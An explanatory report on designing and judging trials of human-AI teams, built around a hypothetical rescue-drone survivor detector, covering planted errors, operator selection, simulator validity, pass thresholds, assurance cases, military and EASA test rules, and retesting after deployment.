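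The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and modelling their logarithm keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 100 per cent. The effects of reliability, pace and their interaction are *fixed effects*, the specific effects the testers want to measure. The differences between operators and between images are *random effects*, because the testers treat these 12 people and 100 images as samples of all the people and images the service will deal with. The model can also allow the faster pace to reduce some operators' accuracy more than others'.

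Even with the model, 12 operators give only a rough estimate of how much operators differ. Testers can check the model by calculating one score per operator and analysing the 12 scores. If the two methods give very different margins, something is probably wrong with the model. Testers should also publish the intraclass correlation, which other researchers need to plan their own trials.

### Planting the machine's mistakes

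To measure how often operators catch the detector's mistakes, testers need a detector that makes enough of them. If it is right 85 per cent of the time, 12 operators who each review 100 images will face wrong advice 180 times in total. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, that is enough to measure the share of mistakes they catch to within about 11 percentage points.

The more accurate a detector is, the harder it is to measure how often operators catch its mistakes. If the detector is right 99 per cent of the time and 12 operators each see 100 of its decisions, they will see about 12 mistakes in all. If they catch half of these, the margin of error on the catch rate is about 28 percentage points. Planting more mistakes would reduce this margin, but people who see many mistakes start looking for them.

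Medical screening shows how much more often people can miss targets when the targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 known cases, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists who screened for breast cancer. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers made up only about 1 per cent of what the radiologists saw. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in normal work and 12 per cent in the laboratory.

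Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation because people should try harder with patients they believe are real. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also found that people missed fewer targets in a laboratory search task when targets were more common.

These studies concern rare targets, not rare machine errors, but operators checking a detector probably behave similarly. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation makes people worse at catching its remaining failures. If testers plant mistakes in half of the images, operators may catch most of them, and the service may wrongly conclude that they will do as well at work, where only one image in a hundred contains a mistake.

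The safest design keeps the machine's mistakes as rare as in real use and recruits more people. If each operator sees one mistake and about half of them catch it, the testers would need about 96 operators for a margin of error of 10 percentage points. If they can't recruit that many, they can give one group the realistic error rate and another group a higher one. The difference between the groups roughly shows how much the higher rate distorts the result. A trial with frequent mistakes can still help testers choose between two screens, as long as they do not present its catch rate as the rate to expect in service.

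The mistakes also have to be realistic. The best source is the detector's own record, because its real mistakes have patterns, such as missing people covered in dust. Inventing mistakes is riskier, since an absurd one may damage trust more than a subtle one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicted that people would use an AI less after it made errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. The prediction was based on earlier findings that people judge a system as less accurate when it fails at something easy.

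Operators should not be able to guess when the machine will make a mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, placed errors at early, middle or late steps and gave each participant one trial with no error.

Planted cases must not cause harm. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and any who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case learned then that the patient was not real. A rescue service should plant mistakes only in exercises, because in a real search even a few seconds spent on a false alert could matter.

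### Choosing and training the operators

A *golden crew* is a hand-picked team of unusually good operators. Developers like to use one for demonstrations because it makes the machine look good, but its results are a poor guide to how ordinary users will perform. If operators' scores vary with a standard deviation of 12 points and the service picks people only from the better half, their average will be about 10 points above the average for all operators, which is twice the improvement the trial is designed to detect. A golden crew can also make the detector look useless, because people who already find nearly every survivor have little to gain from its advice.

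The opposite mistake is to use whoever is easiest to recruit. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students to study AI in legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. Many experiments on human-AI teams are also far removed from real jobs. Of the 54 studies that Hughes and Habli reviewed, 17 took place in commercial video games and only five concerned disaster response. Students can help testers find a confusing button, but the final trial should use the people who will do the job, or close substitutes. Experienced operators notice different things in an image than students do, and they have more to lose by being wrong.

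The service should first define the population, for example "operators with at least one year's experience who have not used this detector". It can then choose participants at random from its staff list and report how many people refused. If it uses separate groups, it should divide the operators by experience before assigning them at random, so that each group gets a similar mix of experience.

Training affects the result as much as participant selection does. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from generative AI now but succeed with it after six months of learning. A trial that gives everyone ten minutes of instruction therefore measures the combined effect of the detector and the poor training.

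Testers can instead train everyone to a stated level. They might require operators to judge 16 of 20 practice images correctly and to name two conditions in which the detector often fails. The practice test must be long enough that people are unlikely to pass by guessing. A person who guesses on yes-or-no questions has about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 right, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of getting at least 16 out of 20. The testers should report how long the training took and how many people never reached the level. They should not train people better than the service will. If new operators will get a two-hour course, giving trial participants two days of coaching would also produce a golden crew.

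### Limiting the measures and fixing the analysis

Measuring people can change what they do. An operator who has just answered "Is the detector deceptive?" may check the next alert more carefully. Testers should therefore record reliance before asking about trust, or give the questionnaire to only half of the operators between sessions and compare how the two halves then behave. Green and colleagues advise using few surveys in operational tests, where missions are long and tired people answer carelessly.

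Extra measures also produce more false findings, and with few operators these look convincing because only large correlations count as significant. In a group of 12, a correlation between two measures has to reach about 0.58.

The remedy is to choose one main response and write down the analysis before collecting any data. For the drone trial, the plan should state:

- the main response, such as the percentage of images judged correctly
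- the smallest difference that would matter to the service
- the number of operators and the rule for stopping
- the statistical model
- the reasons for excluding anyone, and what happens to the data of people who drop out

The last item matters because people may leave one condition more often than another, as METR found when developers avoided tasks they had to do without AI. Testers can still explore the other measures, but they should label those findings as leads for the next trial. If they have to change the main response, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks them to report both the original and new analyses.

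The same guidelines suggest a form for the final claim that makes overstatement difficult. The final claim repeats the people, task and comparison from the claim under test, and adds the size of the effect with its margin of error, and the period. The rescue service might first write, "Over two weeks, trained operators judged 5 per cent more recorded images correctly with the detector than without it." It would have to correct two faults before publishing that sentence. A rise from 80 to 85 per cent is 5 percentage points, or about 6 per cent, and the sentence gives no margin of error.

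### Too many situations to test

Some testers object that designed experiments cannot work for autonomous machines because there are too many combinations of conditions to test. A drone may encounter any combination of weather, light, terrain, obstacles and people. Twenty factors with three levels each make about 3.5 billion combinations. The Department of Defense's guidebook for autonomous systems estimates that an autonomous machine could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios.

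Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that testers cannot use statistics to infer how a machine will perform in untested conditions. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a sample of a thousand, but only by sampling in a known way from a known population. Nobody knows how often a drone will meet each combination of conditions, so testers cannot draw a representative sample. The machine may also respond abruptly to a small change, so good results under two sets of conditions do not guarantee a good result under conditions between them. Adding a human partner further multiplies the combinations to test.

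Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, accept much of this but want to keep designed experiments. They point out that aircraft testers do not fly at every combination of speed and altitude either. Those testers know from aerodynamics which factors matter, so they can test near the limits and draw conclusions about the space between. Testers of an autonomous machine lack that knowledge, so they should first find out what drives its decisions.

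For example, suppose testers vary the smoke, the light and the distance, but every dummy survivor wears an orange jacket. A detector that has only learned to find orange will pass every run, and a thousand more runs of the same kind will not expose the flaw. The flaw stays hidden because the testers never varied the jacket color, not because they tried too few combinations.

Porter and colleagues would have testers list the decisions the machine makes and define a good decision for each. Experts in the task then say which information ought to matter, and experts in the machine say what is likely to confuse it. Some factors will emerge only from experiments, so testing has to proceed in stages. Three methods can help:

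- **Sequential testing** uses the results of each round to plan the next. A first round can try many factors cheaply. Eight runs are enough to include every pair of settings of 20 two-level factors at least once. They may reveal a failure that occurs whenever two settings coincide, though not one that needs three settings or happens only occasionally. Later rounds concentrate on the factors that seemed to matter.
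- **Boundary search** looks for the conditions in which behaviour changes sharply. If the detector works when visibility is 64 metres and fails at zero, testers can try 32 metres, then 16 or 48, and find the limit to within a metre in six runs. This shortcut assumes that there is only one limit. The guidebook describes software that searches large simulated spaces for such regions, which testers can then check with real machines.
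- **Free play** gives operators a goal and lets them pursue it without a script. They may do things the testers never considered, such as sending two drones through the same doorway.

In sequential testing, if testers check for a significant difference after each of five equal batches of data and stop as soon as they find one, their chance of a false alarm rises from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. They can avoid this by deciding in advance to use stricter significance thresholds for the early checks.

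No experiment can guarantee good behaviour in every situation. That objection is correct, but it is much weaker against the trials in this section, which compare a few stated conditions. A factorial trial can show that operators cope worse with an unreliable detector when they are rushed, even if it provides no evidence about performance in snow. The two reports also disagree less than they seem to, since both recommend letting testers see how the machine reaches its decisions.

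For a human-machine team, it makes sense to search the huge space of test conditions with the machine alone first, because simulated runs cost much less than operators' time. The testers can then bring in people for the conditions where the search found problems. Free play comes last because each crew creates its own situation, which makes the results hard to compare. If one crew loses a drone in a doorway, the testers cannot tell from that incident alone whether the doorway, the second drone or the crew caused the loss, but they can make the number of drones a factor in the next experiment.

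## Moving from simulator to field and reaching a verdict

A rescue service cannot trap people in a collapsed building to test its detector, so most of its evidence has to come from exercises that differ from a real search. Before deciding whether to use the detector, the service has to judge which results will hold in the field and whether those results are good enough.

### What each test setting can show

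Testers can choose from five main settings:

| Setting | Drone example | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated participants | Language models play the operators | Whether the software and scoring work, and which team structures to try with people | Human attention, tiredness, fear and skill |
| Desktop task | Operators judge recorded images | Accuracy and reliance over many identical cases | A changing scene and other duties |
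| Virtual reality | Operators search a simulated building | Awareness, handovers and dangerous failures | Physical effort, real danger and unforeseen equipment faults |
| Mixed live and virtual trial | A real drone flies in a training yard while software adds smoke to its camera picture | How real people and equipment cope with events that are too risky to stage | Anything the simulation gets wrong |
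| Live operational test | Ordinary crews search a training site | Whether the team can do the job with real radios, weather and equipment | Rare events, exact repetition, and dangers that safety rules exclude |

Military testers call mixed trials *live, virtual and constructive* testing. The live part uses real people and equipment, the virtual part uses real people operating simulated equipment, and the constructive part simulates everything in software. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook recommends starting with mostly constructive tests and adding the other parts as the system matures. The department's manual for operational tests requires testers to combine live and simulated parts so that they can explore failures safely. Testers must also check how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its surroundings, because inaccuracies such as simulated smoke that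 is thinner than real smoke will make operators seem more capable than they are.

Safety rules can make a live test less realistic than a simulation. In the Army's 2020 trial of robotic vehicles, safety rules limited how fast the vehicles could drive themselves. If nobody may stand near an unstable wall during a live exercise, the exercise cannot show whether operators would keep a rescuer away from it, but a simulator can.

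A simulator can show which of two designs is better even when its scores are wrong. Suppose operators find 90 per cent of survivors with screen A and 84 per cent with screen B in a simulator, then 78 and 72 per cent in a training yard. The simulator overstated both scores by 12 points but correctly showed that A is 6 points better. Researchers who use driving simulators call this *relative validity*, and use *absolute validity* to mean that the scores themselves match those in the field. A service choosing between two screens needs only relative validity, but one that requires operators to find at least 85 per cent of survivors needs absolute validity. Testers can check for both by running a few of the same scenarios in the simulator and the field.

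### The same task on a screen and in real buildings

*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) compared how people behaved in virtual and real-world versions of human-robot teaming. Each participant guarded two server rooms in separate university buildings, each patrolled by a robot. The robots sent an alert when they detected a "hacker", who needed 30 seconds at the keyboard to take over a server. To stop the attack, the participant had to get within a metre of the hacker. Participants also had to keep the servers cool, which they could do from a monitoring room until a server passed 80°C, when they had to go to the server itself.

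Fourteen people did this in the real buildings, and 14 did it in a detailed replica on a computer screen, without a headset. The researchers measured how fast each person walked and set the on-screen character to the same speed. Everyone completed three 15-minute trials, with four pauses in each for questions about the situation, and filled in questionnaires on trust and workload.

The two groups did not differ significantly in trust, awareness or performance. In the final trial, scores for dealing with hackers averaged 0.88 in the real buildings and 0.91 on the screen. Workload in that trial was higher in the real buildings, at 70 out of 100 compared with 58 on the screen, but the difference across all three trials was not significant. People in the real buildings reported more physical demand, and people at the screen reported more mental demand.

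The evidence from Dallas and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that virtual trials are a good proxy for performance and general human factors, because failing to find a difference does not show that two settings are equivalent. With 14 people per group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, at least about 1.1 standard deviations. To show equivalence, testers should first decide the largest difference they can ignore, then show that the whole plausible range for the true difference falls within that limit. If they could ignore a difference of 0.05 in the hacker scores, this trial would not show equivalence, because the screen group's true score could plausibly be from 0.03 lower to 0.09 higher than the other group's.

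The groups also worked differently. People in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the screens, while people in the replica more often patrolled. Those in the real buildings tended to describe the robots as limited tools, such as "pagers", while those in the replica tended to describe them as assistants. The researchers who sorted these comments knew which group each came from, so their expectations may have influenced the contrast. But a difference in strategy is plausible, because hurrying between real buildings is more tiring than pressing a key.

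Awareness scores predicted performance in the simulator but not in the real buildings. This result is tentative because there were so few participants, but it suggests a practical risk. A display that improves awareness might raise performance in a simulator, where operators use what they know to decide where to patrol, but it might do little in the field if the outcome depends on how fast someone can reach the survivor.

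Dallas and colleagues review earlier comparisons of virtual and real settings, which had mixed results. One found no significant difference in awareness when people did identical search-and-rescue tasks in both. In another, people who trained with construction robots in virtual reality developed better awareness than those who trained with real ones, apparently because they could experience failures that were too dangerous to stage. A third found that people let a robot come closer in reality than in virtual reality. A rescue service should therefore not rely on virtual reality alone to decide how close to people its drone may fly.

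### Language models as stand-ins for people

Simulated participants make it possible to run far more trials than most laboratories could run with people. Kotalwar and colleagues found that adding simulated colleagues lowered an AI agent's score. They ran 1,482 sessions, testing each of 13 combinations of team members and working methods three times on each of 38 data-analysis tasks.

However, one language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played both the AI agent and all its human colleagues, and only their private instructions differed. Telling a model to act as a specialist does not give it knowledge that the agent lacks, and the simulated colleagues probably made many of the same mistakes as the agent. The experiment may therefore underestimate what a real specialist would add.

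Rehearsing a trial with models in place of people can reveal ambiguous instructions, missing log fields or a way of organising the team that is clearly worse than the others. Testers still need people to measure how often operators catch mistakes, how much they trust the machine and how hard they find the work. A model can fill in a workload questionnaire, but its answers do not measure the workload of a person who has watched a screen for five hours.

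Kotalwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated collaborators reproduced key patterns in the behaviour of real participants. That is a good reason to use simulated collaborators when deciding which team structures to try first. Testers should then run some of the same sessions with people and check whether the structure that did best in simulation still does best.

### Turning many measures into a decision

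Testers should set *thresholds*, the results that the team must reach, before the trial starts. Someone who already knows that operators scored 83 per cent can easily justify a threshold of 82. The September 2025 guidebook likewise recommends documenting the acceptable risks and ranges of behaviour before deployment. The service's current performance is a sensible starting point. If operators miss four survivors per 100 images without the detector, the service can require that they miss no more than four with it. The people who will answer for missed survivors should choose this number rather than leave it to the company that sells the detector.

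A result slightly better than the threshold may not be enough to show that a requirement is met. Suppose the service requires operators to judge 80 per cent of images correctly, and they score 83 per cent with a margin of error of about 7 points. The true figure could be as low as 76 per cent. Testers can call a requirement *met* if the whole plausible range is on the right side of the threshold, *failed* if the whole range is on the wrong side, and *undecided* otherwise. The service might accept an undecided result for speed but not for missed survivors.

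The list of compulsory requirements should be short, because each added requirement gives a good detector another chance to fail. If a detector has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of five independent requirements, it has only a 59 per cent chance of meeting all five (0.9⁵).

Testers also need to report results by condition. Suppose that 70 of the 100 images in the drone trial were taken in clear air and 30 in smoke, and that the testers had planned to compare them. These invented results add up to the totals given earlier:

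| | Correct without advice | Correct with advice | Missed survivors without advice | Missed survivors with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air (70 images) | 58 | 63 | 2 | 2 |
| Smoke (30 images) | 22 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| **All images** | **80** | **83** | **4** | **7** |

The overall gain of three correct answers combines a gain of five in clear air and a loss of two in smoke. The additional missed survivors are all in smoke. A service that looked only at the overall results might install the detector everywhere or reject it everywhere, when the better choice is probably to use it only in clear air.

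An average says even less about rare disasters. If a failure has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when:

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Testers would need about 3,000 runs without a collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that collisions happen in fewer than one run in 1,000. Forty orders without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. Live trials can rarely provide enough runs, so testers also need other evidence, such as a hazard analysis, a search of simulated conditions and tests of the safeguards that stop the drone. After a severe failure, such as the drone nearly hitting a rescuer, testers should withhold approval until they understand why it happened, even if the average results are good.

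### Linking the claim to the evidence

An *assurance case* sets out why people should believe the final claim. Testers divide the claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence, and they explain how the evidence supports it. The guidebook also recommends listing and answering *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false.

For the detector, the main claim might be that operators can safely use its advice in clear air. A narrower claim is that they miss no more survivors with the advice than without it, and the trial is the evidence for this. One possible defeater is that operators in the trial only judged images, while in a real search they also talk to the crew by radio. The testers could address this by repeating part of the trial with radio traffic. If they can't, they should narrow the claim to operators with no other duties.

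The guidebook warns that assurance cases take a lot of work and that it is hard to say how much confidence a finished one deserves. People can also end up using them to defend a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it, partly because the people preparing the case assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Someone with no stake in the detector should therefore look for defeaters.

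### A verdict on the detector

Suppose the rescue service set four requirements before its trials. For the last one, the testers used freeze probes in separate simulated searches.

| Requirement | Invented result | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Operators judge more images correctly with the advice | 3 points more, with a plausible range from 3 fewer to 9 more | Undecided |
| They miss no more survivors with the advice, in clear air or in smoke | Clear air: 2 with and without it. Smoke: 5 with it, 2 without | No increase found in clear air, probably failed in smoke |
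| When they disagree with the detector, they follow right advice more often than wrong advice | 47 per cent against 40 | Undecided |
| They foresee changes in the scene as well with the advice as without it | 50 per cent of answers correct with it, 70 without | Probably failed |

The range in the first row assumes that the improvement varied between the 12 operators with a standard deviation of 10 points. The result for smoke is also uncertain, since the three additional misses could come from just three unusually hard images. But a missed survivor may die, so the service should not wait for proof of harm before it restricts the detector. A careful tester might write:

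> Twelve trained operators judged 83 per cent of recorded images correctly with the detector's advice and 80 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the advice, they took 20 seconds per image instead of 30, but they missed more survivors in smoke and, in simulated searches, were worse at foreseeing changes in the scene. The service should not put the detector into general use. It may run a supervised field trial in clear air, with the advice switched off in smoke. A second operator should check every image marked as empty, and someone else should watch for hazards. These results cover one version of the software and operators working alone, not rescue crews.

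The advice cut false alarms from 16 to 10 per 100 images, which would save crews from searching empty rooms. The report should include this benefit, and the detector's developer could cite it to object to the verdict. But the service decided beforehand that the advice must not increase the number of missed survivors, and changing this requirement now would defeat the purpose of setting it.

This verdict does not cover whether the drone may act on its own. Four mismatches went uncorrected in the trial of 40 orders, and the testers would need to know what each could have caused before letting the drone fly near people.

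### What official documents require

The Pentagon's manual for operational tests, which took effect in December 2024, requires a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must also measure how often the system does its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended and how fast it responds, and evaluate the instructions that users receive. The manual also lists "workload", meaning how much work the system can handle, not how hard the operator is working. Testers must withhold some test data from the developers so that nobody can tune the software to pass. The manual sets no general pass mark for a team and leaves that decision to each programme.

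The September 2025 guidebook acknowledges that the department's models and measures for human-autonomy teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature". It also criticises current metrics for relying on single-use test cases that do not treat people and machines as partners. It recommends measuring whether roles and control are clear, what team members know about the situation, and how well they communicate and work together. If a person must approve each action, testers should focus on whether the screen supports an informed decision. If the person only supervises, they should test whether the machine detects anomalies and whether the person responds well to its alerts.

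The guidebook is advisory. It excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it would cover a military version of the drone but not a detector that only advises someone looking at a screen. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems is more relevant to the detector.

The manual is probably still in force. The Department of Defense's official list, *DoD Manuals & Publications*, includes changes up to May 2025 and shows no change to the manual or replacement for it. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists the manual's parent instruction among current policies. In a newer document, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, still tells its offices to follow that instruction.

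The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a more detailed scheme. Its 2024 guidance separates AI that assists a person (level 1) from human-AI teaming (level 2), and divides teaming into *cooperation* and *collaboration*. In cooperation, the AI follows a division of tasks that people have fixed in advance. In collaboration, the person and the AI share an understanding of the situation and can change who does what. Under the guidance, developers should design collaborative systems to support shared situation awareness. On this scale, the detector is level 1, while a drone that replans the search with its operator would be level 2. The guidance is not binding, but in November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

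### Whether anyone has the staff to apply the rules

The office that wrote the Pentagon's manual has lost much of its staff, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell less sharply, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, so the average rose from about three programmes per post to almost four.

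Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortcomings would reach troops. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO reported this as a risk, not a confirmed case, and that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programmes in a fast-track scheme for new weapons.

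Monitoring after deployment looks weak too. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes another GAO report, based on a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in service. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

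Outsiders can check less than before because the Pentagon's testing office has removed its public reports from its website, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is legitimate, but the removal also hides evidence that Congress and the public have used to judge whether weapons work.

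The Pentagon is speeding up its purchases of autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter according to which "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems expand. Combat is realistic but a poor substitute for a trial, because it offers no comparison group and often no reliable ground truth, and people may die before anyone discovers a fault.

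### Why the verdict expires

A verdict applies to one version of a machine, used by particular people for a particular job, and all three change. A software update can make a detector more accurate but shift its mistakes to images where operators have learned to trust it. As operators gain experience, they may learn when the detector fails, or they may stop checking it because it is usually right.

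Operators can also lose the skills they need to check the machine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Other changes at the centres may have contributed, but a rescue service should take the possible loss of skill seriously, because its operators must search alone whenever the detector is off.

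People also find new uses for equipment. The September 2025 guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for stationary targets such as buildings. Crews later learned to use it against moving vehicles. A rescue crew might start using its drone to look for missing hikers in woodland at night, although nobody has tested it in those conditions.

The Pentagon's manual requires programmes to plan for such changes, including which measurements to repeat during service and what will trigger a new test. Testers must also support ways to detect when incoming data no longer resemble the test data, and to switch the system off or return to an earlier version. In a separate report, GAO recommended that test policy require repeated testing and continuing input from users. The department fully accepted only seven of the report's 13 recommendations.

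For the rescue service, a plan might look like this:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New detector version or camera | The fixed set of images, then a short trial with operators |
| Operators have used the detector for six months | An exercise with planted mistakes |
| Possible loss of skill | Searches without the detector, compared with scores from before its introduction |
| New kind of search | Trials in the new conditions, starting with recorded images |
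| A severe failure or near miss | The hazard analysis and every test that should have revealed the problem |

To reduce retesting, the guidebook recommends keeping safety-critical software separate from the rest, with thorough tests for changes to critical parts and lighter ones for everything else. But in a human-machine team, a change that looks minor to a programmer can affect safety. If an update turns the detector's alerts from yellow to red, the flight software stays the same, but operators may accept more of the alerts. Any change to what the operator sees should therefore count as critical until a short trial shows otherwise.

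Between tests, the service should record the software version, the conditions, the detector's advice, the operator's decision and what the crew found. Simple counts from these records can reveal a problem. In the trial, operators' final answers matched the advice on 86 of 100 images. Suppose they match on 97 of 100 in service, while the detector is still right on 85. Operators would then be rejecting the advice on three images, so they would be accepting at least 12 of the detector's 15 mistakes. In the trial, they accepted nine.

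These records rarely include survivors whom both the operator and the detector missed, because crews do not normally search places that both have marked as empty. To look for such misses, the service can have a second person re-examine a random sample of the images from those places. If 3 per cent of all such images show a survivor whom the second person can spot, a sample of 100 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the rate is 0.5 per cent, the chance is only about 39 per cent, so the service should combine the results over many months. The second person should check the images soon after each search, while a crew can still go back for anyone found.
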